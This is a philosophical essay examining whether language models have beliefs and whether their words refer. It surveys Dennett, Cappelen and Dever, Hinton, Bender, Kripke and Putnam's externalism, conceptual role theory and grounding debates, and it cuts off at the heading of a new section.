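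Language models are unlike the lectern because people constantly use the stance to predict new things about them. The stance does sometimes fail. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon looks at the boy and says, "That boy is my son!" The surgeon is his mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models kept giving this answer even when the riddle said that the *mother* had died in the crash. Nobody would predict that answer from a rational agent who had read the question. But people make similar mistakes. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah. Dennett allows for such lapses and says that when someone's rationality breaks down badly enough, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

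Block's lookup table is a more serious problem for Dennett. At least in conversation, it would be as predictable as Aunt Bertha, so by his criterion it would have beliefs. Dennett's best defence is his account of what it takes to be predictable in many different ways. A simple thermostat has a state we might call the belief that the room is cold, but if someone connected it to a water tank, the same state would be about the water level. Suppose the thermostat could also see people shivering, infer that it was probably somewhere cold when told it was in Winnipeg in December, and shop around for fuel. Its states would then play many more roles, and it would no longer work if someone connected it to a tank. Dennett argues that a system this versatile must have a rich internal organisation that fits its surroundings.

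This seems right about any machine someone could build. The table is an exception, but nobody could build it. If conceivable exceptions matter, as Block thought, then successful prediction is evidence of belief, but belief does not consist in it. One can accept that and still use the intentional stance to find out which real machines have beliefs.

### Going whole hog

In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the argument from evidence and take it much further. They start with ordinary observations. When someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference*, and the user replies that Gareth Evans did, it admits the mistake and corrects it. It can also plan a weekend in Paris and give reasons for its suggestions.

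They then infer further mental states from what they have observed:

- Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them.
- Answering is an action, so anything that answers has intentions, and therefore goals.
- Anything that can choose actions to suit its goals, and answers to suit questions, can reason.

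They conclude that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", on a par with humans. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

Cappelen and Dever think most of their opponents work in the wrong order, starting with a theory of understanding or the details of the computation and then asking whether a model qualifies. To find out whether someone called Nora knows Mandarin, we would have a native speaker chat with her. We wouldn't look inside her head or wait for linguists to agree on what a language is. Cappelen and Dever see no reason to treat a model differently.

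They also say that the Chinese room and the octopus don't weaken their argument. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer. We already knew he could conceivably be innocent, so that possibility gives us no reason to change our minds. Likewise, a story about a conceivable machine that talks without understanding is no evidence that *this* machine doesn't understand. A critic has to name something that understanding requires and show that language models lack it.

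That is a good reply to anyone who relies on thought experiments alone, but what we know about how a machine works can still matter. If we learned that Jones was an actor on a film set, the knife would no longer be evidence of murder. A critic may say that a model's fluent answers are likewise no longer evidence of understanding once we know it was trained on human text, which is a fact about actual models rather than a thought experiment.

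The inferences are more convincing than the observations they start from. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who agrees that Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows the answer. Adam can't easily explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right, or why he should ask it another. He would do better to deny that Claude answered him at all and say that it produced text he could use as an answer.

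Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. They would put our reliability at well over 99%, since hardly anyone thinks that more than one refrigerator in a hundred has mental states. They accept that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, may have fooled some people, but not for long. In one transcript, a vice-president who doesn't know he is typing to a program calls the conversation ridiculous after the program has sent four sentences.

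This record is less impressive than it looks. Someone who lived where every large white bird was a swan could identify swans for decades without a mistake, just by looking for large white birds. Until a few years ago, everything that could hold a long, sensible conversation was a person, so someone who judged by conversation would have been right every time, whether they were detecting minds or only fluency. Being right that refrigerators don't have minds doesn't show which one they were detecting, because refrigerators aren't fluent either. Cappelen and Dever point out that we also credit very strange creatures in fiction with minds, but those creatures usually talk, so they rarely help to settle the question.

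### Hinton's argument from good prediction

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make language models possible, argues that training a system to predict text well forces it to understand. In a New Yorker profile, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), he said that people who call chatbots glorified autocomplete haven't thought about what really good autocomplete would take. To be really good at predicting the next word, he said, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way."

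*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a transcript on the internet in which a student asks an old physics professor a question. The professor thinks in silence and then answers. The transcript contains none of that thinking, so to predict the answer, a model has to find its own way there from the question.

In 1985, Hinton built a small language model as a theory of how people learn what words mean, R&D World reports. It learned features for each word and used the features of earlier words to predict the next one. Large models do this on a far larger scale, and he thinks people understand language in much the same way. According to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), nobody gives a model anything like a dictionary, so it has to develop its own way of representing what words mean.

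Hinton's argument depends on how good "really good" prediction is. Suppose that only one token in a 1,000-token passage, such as the name of the murderer, requires understanding, and that understanding would raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty on that token would fall by ln 9, or about 2.2, but the average penalty over the passage would fall by only 0.0022 per token. A model could therefore do well on average by learning grammar and common phrases while understanding very little. But once it has learned those, it can improve only on the hard tokens, so the argument gets stronger as prediction gets better.

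The statistician Andrew Gelman disagrees with Geoff Hinton, objecting that people can get by with very little understanding too. In *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*, Gelman (2023) says that in research meetings he often says whatever a problem reminds him of, and his colleagues find this useful. Now and then he has to stop and reason the problem through, which feels to him as different as running does from jogging. He suspects that Hinton concentrates so consistently that he doesn't recognise the shallower kind of thinking, and so credits chatbots with something they aren't doing.

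Gelman is right that much useful talk needs little thought, but the professor's answer did need thought, and a system that reliably predicted such answers would need some substitute for it. A reader of Gelman's blog found a bigger gap in Hinton's argument by asking how he knows that understanding is the *only* way to predict well. One could equally argue that ChatGPT predicts well without understanding, so there must be another way. Hinton needs an independent reason to think the other ways fail. He has one for simple memorising, because a model has to deal with far more sentences than it could ever have seen. But there may be methods between memorising and understanding that the argument doesn't rule out.

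### "It only predicts the next token"

The people Hinton was answering argue that a model can't understand because it only predicts the next token. Cappelen and Dever call this the "just an X" fallacy. A model that predicts tokens may also do other things, just as a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but is also worth a hundred dollars.

People who make this objection also confuse what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, conclude that next-token prediction is how a model acquires a language and implies nothing about how the model uses it. They compare the training to a formal method for testing whether a string belongs to a language, which removes the string's tokens one by one and checks at each step that the language contains a string with that ending.

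Proponents are right that training a model to predict text doesn't exclude understanding, though the training does explain some of its behaviour, such as why a base model repeats popular falsehoods. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and this produced brains that can do many other things, such as solve crosswords. In the same way, training for prediction may have produced a system that reasons, if reasoning helped it to predict.

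The comparison with evolution also counts against Hinton. Evolution selected both bacteria and crows for successful reproduction, but only crows can work out how to use a tool. Knowing what a process selects for doesn't tell us which abilities it has produced, so we can't tell from the training objective alone whether a model understands.

*The Cathedral and the Stones*, a blog post, describes an experiment in which Anthropic examined the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming verse. The model picked out possible rhyme words before it began the line that would end with one of them. This refutes the idea that a system that produces one token at a time can't look past the next word, though it doesn't show that the model understood the poem.

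Grzankowski and colleagues reply to a more careful objection that a critic might raise, that prediction explains everything a model does, so there is no need to mention beliefs. They argue that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better, and often the two don't compete. For example, most people accept both that someone went to the kitchen because they wanted coffee and that they went because certain neurons fired. A critic who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a model has to explain why the firing of neurons doesn't rule them out in a person.

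The explanation without beliefs is simpler, but it is not always better, because it is much less informative. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look. If a model takes the test, its training to predict text can explain either answer, "in the basket" or "in the box". The claim that the model keeps track of what Sally believes is riskier, because it predicts that the model will also pass other tests of the same ability.

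A rival explanation is that the model has learned surface patterns from the many Sally-Anne stories in its training data. If so, it should fail when someone changes the story in ways that break the pattern, for example by making the box transparent, and researchers can test this. The claim that the model only predicts the next token is compatible with both explanations, so it can't help us choose between them.

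### Evidence from a system trained on human text

Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI at the Computer History Museum in California on 25 March 2025. Bubeck had led a well-known 2023 paper arguing that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender said that the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. She argued that answers that look like reasoning show only how closely a model has modelled its training data. She added that nobody can check the claim while companies keep those data hidden.

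Bubeck argued that models understand, but his thesis was weaker than Cappelen and Dever's. He said that benchmarks can't show understanding, and that you have to talk to a system to see how deep it can go. He also called understanding "in the eye of the beholder". Bender and colleagues had used almost the same words about coherence, to argue that a model's text has none of its own. He suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped you to understand more, instead of whether it understands. A telescope can also pass that test, although it understands nothing. He ended by saying that understanding is a continuum and that models are both parrot and spark.

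Bender's point about training data is the best reply to the argument from behaviour. The value of a piece of behaviour as evidence depends on how likely it would be *without* the mental state in question. Suppose a jay hides some food while a rival watches, and later comes back alone and moves it. Say this has a probability of 0.5 if the jay represents what its rival knows, and 0.05 if it doesn't. The behaviour is ten times likelier on the first hypothesis, so someone who started at even odds should now be about 91% confident in it. Now suppose a language model writes a story in which a jay does the same thing. Human writing is full of characters who move things because someone saw them, so the model might write the story with a probability of 0.9 if it represents what the rival knows, and 0.6 if it doesn't. The same reader should end up only 60% confident. (These numbers are invented.)

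*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) proposes that people who study AI should learn from research on animal minds. But language models, unlike jays, have been trained on millions of descriptions of how clever creatures behave.

The objection is much stronger for some kinds of behaviour than for others. When a model writes that it feels lonely, its training on lonely people's writing fully explains the statement. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training plausibly explains a model's reports of conscious experience, and that this explanation competes with the claim that the model has such experiences. But the assistant that objects to a meeting on Thursday is responding to a fact about the office that the user told it half an hour ago, which its training data can't have contained. Training may have taught it how to use such facts, but people also learn much of their reasoning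 from others, and that reasoning is still their own.

Bender's objection greatly weakens the evidence where a model could have picked up the behaviour from similar text, but much less where a correct answer depends on new information. The objection can't show that a model is *only* modelling its training data when it handles new information, unless "modelling the data" includes any ability that someone could acquire by learning from text. Modelling the data in that broad sense would not rule out understanding.

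### Satnavs, thermometers and chess computers

The argument from behaviour may also prove too much. Cappelen and Dever suggest that people mean it literally when they say ChatGPT told them something, because they stand by the claim when challenged. Someone who says that ChatGPT told them how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did and describe the directions, whereas someone who calls a refrigerator angry will take it back and say that the ice machine keeps turning off. But a driver who says "the satnav told me to turn left" will stand by that too. The satnav also reliably answers a huge number of questions about routes, which by Cappelen and Dever's principles is evidence that it has knowledge, beliefs and goals.

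Gomes and Shyam's positive argument has the same problem. They borrow the philosopher Alexander Bird's account of evidence as knowledge that someone uses to gain more knowledge. Kepler worked out his laws from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton used those laws to work out a law of gravity, so Kepler's laws were evidence for Newton even though nobody had observed them directly. Gomes and Shyam point out that people have learned about chess and protein folding from the output of AI systems. Because that output has served as evidence, they count it as knowledge, and they think the systems have that knowledge. But a doctor can also learn that a patient has a fever from a thermometer reading of 39 °C, and the thermometer doesn't know anything.

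Dennett would accept some of these results. He says that a thermostat has a few very thin beliefs, a view Searle found absurd, and that it differs from us only in richness. This position is consistent, but it makes "language models have beliefs" a less exciting claim. The more interesting question is how much richer a model's beliefs are than a thermostat's, and they seem to be much richer. A satnav can use its stored map only to plan and describe routes, whereas a model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia can use this fact to answer a quiz question, correct a letter or spot that a forged passport names the wrong city.

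Grzankowski and colleagues take a middle position, which they call modest inflationism. They apply "belief" and "desire" to models only in an undemanding sense, and set aside states that seem to demand a great deal of a mind, such as conscious experience. On one such undemanding account, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the usual role of a belief in producing behaviour. They admit that this may leave out much of what human belief involves, but think a model with such states would still have something real and mental, which they call "F-belief".

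This is easier to defend than the claim that ChatGPT is on a par with humans. But it also goes beyond what the argument from behaviour can establish, since Fodor's account requires a particular kind of state inside the system. A conversation with a language model can give us good reason to expect such a state, but a chess computer may have such states too, and we would have to examine the internals of either machine to find out.

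## Can a model's words refer to things it has never met?

An assistant can believe that the office is closed on Thursday only if something inside it is about that office. But the assistant has never been to the office or, if it learned from text alone, to any other place. People usually call this the problem of grounding, and most of the dispute is about reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out. In a 2022 survey reported by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

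### Borrowing reference from other people

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) asks whether a language model that prints a sentence is more like a person who writes it or more like ants that happen to trace it in the sand. In the example, the ants trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anybody.

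Luke's beliefs about Peano can't be what connects the name to the man, so they don't explain how Luke differs from the ants. Suppose his only source is a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. Then everything of substance that he believes about Peano is false of Peano and true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true, but it is plainly false.

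The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made arguments of this kind in the 1970s. Kripke pointed out that someone who knows only that Feynman is a physicist still refers to Feynman when they use his name. In his simplified picture, someone names a thing, other people learn the name and pass it on, and later uses of the name refer to the thing originally named. Putnam considered people who can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", they are mistaken, so "beech" refers to beeches even when they say it. They rely on experts to know the difference.

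Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both believe all the same things about what they call "water". Yet our word refers to H₂O and theirs refers to XYZ, because people on each planet learned to use the word for a different liquid. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head.

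Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism against the argument that a model receives only form, and that form can't determine reference. The strings in the training data have histories: people who wrote "Peano" got the name from other people, in chains that lead back to Peano. Luke has no access to that history and is wrong about where it leads, but it still determines whom he is talking about, so a model shouldn't need access to it either. If the model belongs to a community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its word refers to him too.

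This conflicts with Bender and Koller's view less than it may seem to. They argued that a system can't learn from text alone how words relate to the world, whereas Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the system's words refer to things in it. The octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though the octopus couldn't recognize one. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything, as a speaker does. They don't claim to have proved even this modest conclusion, because they are unsure whether a model counts as a member of the linguistic community.

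### The intention to use a word as others do

Kripke held that someone who picks up a name joins the chain only if they intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) raises this point against Mandelkern and Linzen. Externalism allows a speaker to refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but it doesn't follow that the speaker can do so without intending to.

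Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated the objection. They deny that a speaker must intend to refer to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, since Luke would then refer to Gödel. They also deny that a speaker must think explicitly about names and communities, since small children refer to things without doing that. That leaves an implicit intention to use the word as everybody else does. Luke has this intention and the ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

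Some of what assistants do looks like the intention Kripke requires. Suppose a user says that "Mercury" in this conversation means a software project. An assistant that uses the name that way, and asks which Mercury the user means when a sentence could be about the planet, is adjusting its use of the name to match the user's. A critic can answer that a real intention requires something more, such as consciousness or goals of one's own. That may be right, but Kripke's condition includes neither, so the critic needs a separate argument for it.

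Luke also differs from a model because, although he never met Peano, he has met people, chalk and arithmetic homework. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, agrees that most words can get their meaning indirectly, through other words. He estimates that someone who had connected about 1,000 words directly to things could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions. Blind people can learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them, because they build on their own experience of other things. Harnad denies only that *every* word could get its meaning from other words, which was the point of his Chinese dictionary. For him, a direct connection is the ability to recognise and handle the thing itself.

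The cases of Peano and the elms show that a speaker can borrow the reference of some words from other people, but a text-only model would have to do this for all its words. Mandelkern and Linzen give one case that bears on this. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and sends messages straight from his brain. He somehow learns to use it, and writes "Get me out of here!" as well as sentences about Peano. Most people would say that Izzy has joined our speech community and refers to Peano.

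That intuition is strong, but it may depend on Izzy's having a human brain and wanting to get out, which make us readily credit him with intentions. If a program sent the same messages, we would still have to ask what, if anything, the program intends.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether reference requires the kind of contact humans have with the world, or whether such contact is just one way to achieve it. It also objects that externalism leaves something undescribed. This objection is understandable because the history of the word "elm" explains what connects a model's "elm" to elms, but that history is the same when a photocopier reproduces the word. To explain what a model does with a word that a photocopier doesn't, we have to look at how the model relates that word to others.

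### Meaning as a role among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend conceptual role theory, the view that a word gets its meaning from how its concept relates to other concepts, rather than from the things it refers to. One of their examples is the postage stamp, a concept related to payment and delivery. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, make them larger than a house for posting very large packages, or replace them with tags that go inside the envelope. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, yet we would recognise these as stamps because people pay for them and attach them to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

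The theory works well for words that refer to nothing. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" although there isn't one, and we can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live. It also works for the terms of physics. Most people who use *f = ma* can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know how force, mass and acceleration depend on one another, and their thoughts about the equation aren't meaningless.

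If meaning is conceptual role, Bender and Koller are wrong to infer what a model can mean from what its training data lack. Piantadosi and Hill say we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other, because we can't infer its meanings from its data, architecture or training objective. They think a system can learn these relations from text because human concepts produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the Moon's movement because gravity produced the movement.

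The obvious difficulty is Twin Earth, where "water" plays exactly the same role in people's thinking as it does on Earth but refers to a different liquid. The compass directions give a simpler example. If you swap north with south and east with west, every relation among the four directions stays the same. North is still opposite south, and east is still a quarter turn clockwise from north. A system that knew only those relations couldn't know which direction each word referred to. Real text offers further clues, such as that polar bears live in the north, but these only connect the four words to other words.

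*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick used GPT-3 to test how much extra the system would need. They drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character marking a position, and gave the model a few examples that paired positions with words like "left" or "northeast". GPT-3 could then apply the words to grids it had not seen, even rotated ones, but smaller models couldn't. The rotated grids matter most because the usual associations of "north" don't help there, so the model has to work out the new direction from the examples.

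As with the colour words of Michael's octopus, the relations were already in place, and a few connections were enough to line them up. But GPT-3's grids were made of text, so the experiment doesn't show a word referring to anything outside text.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some words and not for others. They accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. This view seems fair. Someone who knew everything about how treaties relate to governments, wars and signatures would have most of the concept of a treaty. Proper names are different, because even if a system knew a thousand relations between "Peano" and other words, they might all be true of somebody else.

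### What training selected a state to do

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think people confuse several things when they talk about grounding. In the final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), which they first circulated in 2023, they argue that only one kind of grounding can answer Harnad's question about symbols. The five kinds they distinguish are easiest to see with the word "dog":

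| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
| --- | --- |
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored images, sounds and movements that go with dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | another speaker's use of the word, so that both know they mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | facts about dogs in a store of knowledge, such as a database |

Each of these kinds of grounding, except referential grounding, connects one representation to another. An internal image of a dog, for example, is also just a pattern in the system, so something still has to make it about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore reject Harnad's own solution, which grounded words in copies of sensory patterns.

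One proposal sets two conditions for a state inside a system to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition makes error possible. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because smoke wasn't selected to indicate fire. But evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system for detecting edges, so it is an error when they fire and there is no edge.

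Language models meet the first condition indirectly. People who perceive the world write about it, and the patterns in their writing carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most of us know about enriched uranium in a similarly indirect way.

The second condition is why they care so much about post-training. A base model is trained to predict tokens. If it is continuing an essay by someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the right prediction by the standard of pretraining, whatever the real capital is. When developers then reward the model for accurate answers, "Sydney" becomes an error because the capital is in fact Canberra. States that help the model answer "Canberra" survive this training because they carry information about the real capital. Such a state doesn't have to be reliable. A prey animal that flees from every rustle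 still represents a predator, even though there usually isn't one.

Human raters reward what they think is accurate. If they all believed Australia's capital was Sydney, training would favor the answer "Sydney", so perhaps the model's states only have the function of tracking what raters believe. Biology has the same ambiguity. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at small dark pellets, and one can argue over which of the two its visual system represents. A program can replace the raters in checking answers, but this works best for mathematics and code, not for facts about things like cities or frogs.

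The theory also makes reference depend on history in a way that is hard to accept. Suppose pretraining builds a pattern that carries information about Canberra, and post-training leaves that pattern unchanged. On this theory, the pattern may still have begun to refer to Canberra during post-training.

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a partial answer, though more tentatively. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text with fewer parameters than one that memorises the descriptions. Pretraining could therefore select for states that track the world, because they help with prediction. They think this happens in limited domains, most plausibly in games with fixed rules.

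Harnad replied that Coelho Mollo and Millière were talking about something other than what he had meant. He wants words to mean something *to the system*, which he thinks requires the ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to, such as apples. He thinks no amount of training on text, even with rewards, can supply that ability. The two sides may disagree less than it seems. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language, just as neurons can represent edges without understanding them. A commenter on the post suggested that any well-tuned industrial controller would also pass their test, which they could probably accept. But if a controller passes, the test falls far short of answering what people wanted to know about ChatGPT.

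### Libraries and new names

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) uses the name "bibliotechnism" for the view that language models are technologies like libraries, which contain meaningful text but don't mean anything by it themselves. When an author writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words have what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning and reference. A photocopy of the page has derivative meaning, which comes from the original. According to bibliotechnism, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, so everything they write can have only derivative meaning.

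Lederman and Mahowald think this view can also account for the sentences models write that nobody has written before, though these seem to be a problem for it. They compare a language model with a program that picks each word at random according to how common it is, ignoring the words around it. If that program prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words are copies of words that people used, but the sentence is an accident, like the ants' sentence. A language model's output, by contrast, depends on how people put words together to make sense. In Mandelkern and Linzen's summary, Lederman and Mahowald deny that models belong to our speech community but hold that models' words still refer, because models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

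A newly coined name is harder to explain, because the model has no earlier use to copy. Suppose a shop asks an agent to find out why its website is slow. In the server's logs, the agent finds that somebody has been requesting every price on the site at three each morning, from a different network address each time. It writes in its notes, "I'll call this visitor Nightjar," and two days later, "Nightjar didn't come on Sunday." People have used "nightjar" for a bird, but nobody has used it for this visitor, or even noticed the visitor. If the visitor did come on Sunday, the second note seems to be false, so it seems to be about someone. Yet it is hard to see whose use of the name the agent could have borrowed.

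A bibliotechnist could say that "Nightjar" is short for "the visitor who comes at three", and that the agent borrowed those words from people. But suppose the server's clock is an hour fast, so the visitor really comes at two and nobody comes at three. The name still seems to refer to that visitor, just as "Peano" referred to Peano despite Luke's mistakes. Saying that the reference comes from whoever reads the notes doesn't help much, because the agent might block Nightjar before anyone reads them.

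A better reply for the bibliotechnist is that people can make new names refer by setting up a naming practice in advance. Astronomers, for example, use software that gives a catalogue number to each new object a telescope finds. The number refers to the object before any astronomer has looked at it, though nobody thinks the software has intentions. Perhaps the shop set up a similar practice when it told the agent to investigate and keep notes.

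This works less well the more the agent decides for itself. The astronomers chose what sort of thing would get a number, but nobody told the agent to name anything or decided for it whether a name should stand for a visitor, an address or a single night's visits. If we think the agent decided this, we are close to saying that it intended "Nightjar" to refer to the visitor, which would make it more like a librarian than a library. The example doesn't force anyone to accept this, but anyone who still compares the agent to a library has to explain the name without appealing to such an intention.

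### What can be proved about text

Some researchers have tried to settle mathematically what a learner can get from text. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues studied artificial languages in which a learner has access to assertions, bits of text that give indirect clues to meaning, such as a statement in code that two expressions have the same value. The learner has to represent expressions so that it can always tell which ones are equivalent.

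A learner can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, which Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. In arithmetic, for example, the learner can list all expressions from shortest to longest. To find a label for "2 + 3", the learner goes down the list, querying whether each expression equals "2 + 3", and uses the first match, "5". The expression "1 + 4" gets the same label, so the learner can tell that the two are equivalent without knowing what five is.

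The method fails if an expression's value can depend on context, as "n + 1" does when different programs set *n* to different numbers. Two expressions might agree in the first million contexts and differ in the next. Merrill and colleagues prove that for some classes of such languages, no program can determine from assertions whether two expressions always have the same value.

Natural language is full of expressions that depend on context, such as "I" and "yesterday", so the proof seems to count against models. But it requires the learner to be exactly right about every pair of expressions in every context, even in the hardest language of the class. People don't meet that standard. It is also unclear how much grounding would help, because someone who watched the programs run would still see only a limited number of contexts.

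*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested this on real networks. Models trained on an artificial logic language with strong transparency learned to track which expressions were equivalent. When the researchers removed the transparency but left the rest of the language unchanged, the models became substantially worse at this. The researchers found a similar weakness in English, where replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" can make the true sentence "Lois believes Superman can fly" false. These results only cover models from 2022 and earlier, but the drop suggests that the proof identified a real source of difficulty, even if the problem is less hopeless than the proof implied.

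A second result points the other way. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Mia has a poodle" entails "Mia has a dog". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that one could work out entailments from a model's probabilities if two assumptions hold. The first is that the model has learned the true probabilities of the text exactly. The second is that the writers are what linguists call Gricean speakers, who weigh how much a sentence would tell the reader against the effort of writing it, and that their readers never need anything repeated.

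Sentence *x* then entails sentence *y* exactly when

P(*y* after *x*) / P(end after *x*) = P(*y* after *y*) / P(end after *y*),

where "end" means that the text stops. The right-hand side shows how often such writers repeat a sentence they have just written, compared with stopping. The repetition tells the reader nothing, so it depends only on how much effort *y* takes. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* tells the reader nothing after *x* either, and the two sides match.

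Here is how it might work for the poodle, with invented numbers. After "Mia has a poodle", the text continues with "Mia has a dog" with probability 0.0002 and stops with probability 0.10, a ratio of 0.002. After "Mia has a dog", it repeats that sentence with probability 0.0003 and stops with probability 0.15, also a ratio of 0.002. The ratios match, so the first sentence entails the second. In the other direction, "Mia has a poodle" adds information for someone who knows only that she has a dog. It might follow "Mia has a dog" with probability 0.009, which is 0.06 when divided by the same 0.15 chance of stopping. The ratio for repeating "Mia has a poodle" might be 0.001. These ratios don't match, so having a dog doesn't entail having a poodle.

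*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tested the idea on real models and English sentences. The probabilities did carry information about entailment, but the test worked better when reversed. The theory says writers should tend to avoid entailed sentences because they are redundant, but a relatively likely continuation was a sign of entailment. The researchers then found more entailed sentences in collections of real text than Gricean speakers would write. People repeat what is important, and they state conclusions after giving the supporting details. Mathematical proofs are an extreme case, because every line after the premises follows from earlier ones.

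So the theorem's assumption about writers is false, and the researchers don't yet have a theory of redundancy to replace it. Still, the experiment supports the broader claim that text contains information about which sentences follow from which, and that models learn some of it. Piantadosi and Hill need this claim, but it doesn't help with reference, because a model on Twin Earth could learn all the same entailments from the same text.

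### Images, tools and robots

Most systems in use today get more than text, but adding other kinds of data, such as images, may not be enough to make their words refer to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything its wearer sees, hears and does. Scientists collect lifetimes of these recordings from millions of people and train a model to predict the next few seconds. The model would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could want, but, like a language model, it would still be predicting the next item in a sequence recorded from other people's lives. If predicting recorded words can't make a system's states refer to the world, it isn't obvious why predicting recorded sights should.

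Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, is a worse candidate for reference than a text-only model with post-training. This seems too strict. To match a photograph with "a dog on a beach", CLIP needs states that carry information about whether there is a dog in the picture, and training keeps those states because they carry that information. If learning to predict moves in a game can select for states about the game, as they allow, learning to match pictures with captions should be able to select for states about dogs.

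Bender and Koller aimed their argument at systems that had only text, so images make a difference to it. An assistant that can find the coconut in a photograph has a connection between the word "coconut" and coconuts that the octopus in their thought experiment lacked.

When an agent uses a tool to read the thermometer in a warehouse freezer, its report of −12 °C depends on the freezer's current temperature, and no training text could have contained that reading. Looking up a word in a database gives the agent epistemic grounding, but that leads only to more text. The thermometer reading also arrives as text, so Searle would say that it is one more squiggle, and Harnad would say that the agent can't recognise the cold. For an externalist, though, the causal chain from the freezer to the report is shorter and better than the one that links a model's use of "Peano" to Peano.

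Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a robot body does not by itself help a language model's words refer to things. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction like "bring me an apple" into steps, and separate software moves the robot. The language model gets no feedback on whether the robot found the apple, so its word "apple" refers to apples no better than before. For RT-2, by contrast, developers trained the model itself to turn camera images and instructions into movements. This kind of training keeps internal states because they help the robot get hold of the right object. Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post adds Google's Gemini Robotics as a more recent example. Even Harnad says that a language model that was also an autonomous robot would have a chance of meaning what it says, provided it could cope with the world about as well as a person.

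Someone who shares Bender's view can still object that models aren't accountable for what they say. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only the people in a conversation with a model make commitments and answer for them, and that no architecture or body could change this. Being accountable is a position in a social practice, so a test of what the system can do won't detect it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that position. Giving a model images or a robot body doesn't answer this objection, but the objection isn't really about reference.

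LeCun's complaint is partly about data, and training robots on video and movement goes some way to meeting it. His complaint is also about predicting what an action will do. RT-2 can go from an image and an instruction to a movement without predicting the result, so its "apple" might refer to apples even if it lacks a world model in LeCun's sense. V-JEPA 2-AC does have a world model, but it has no words.

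## Do models build internal models of what text describes?

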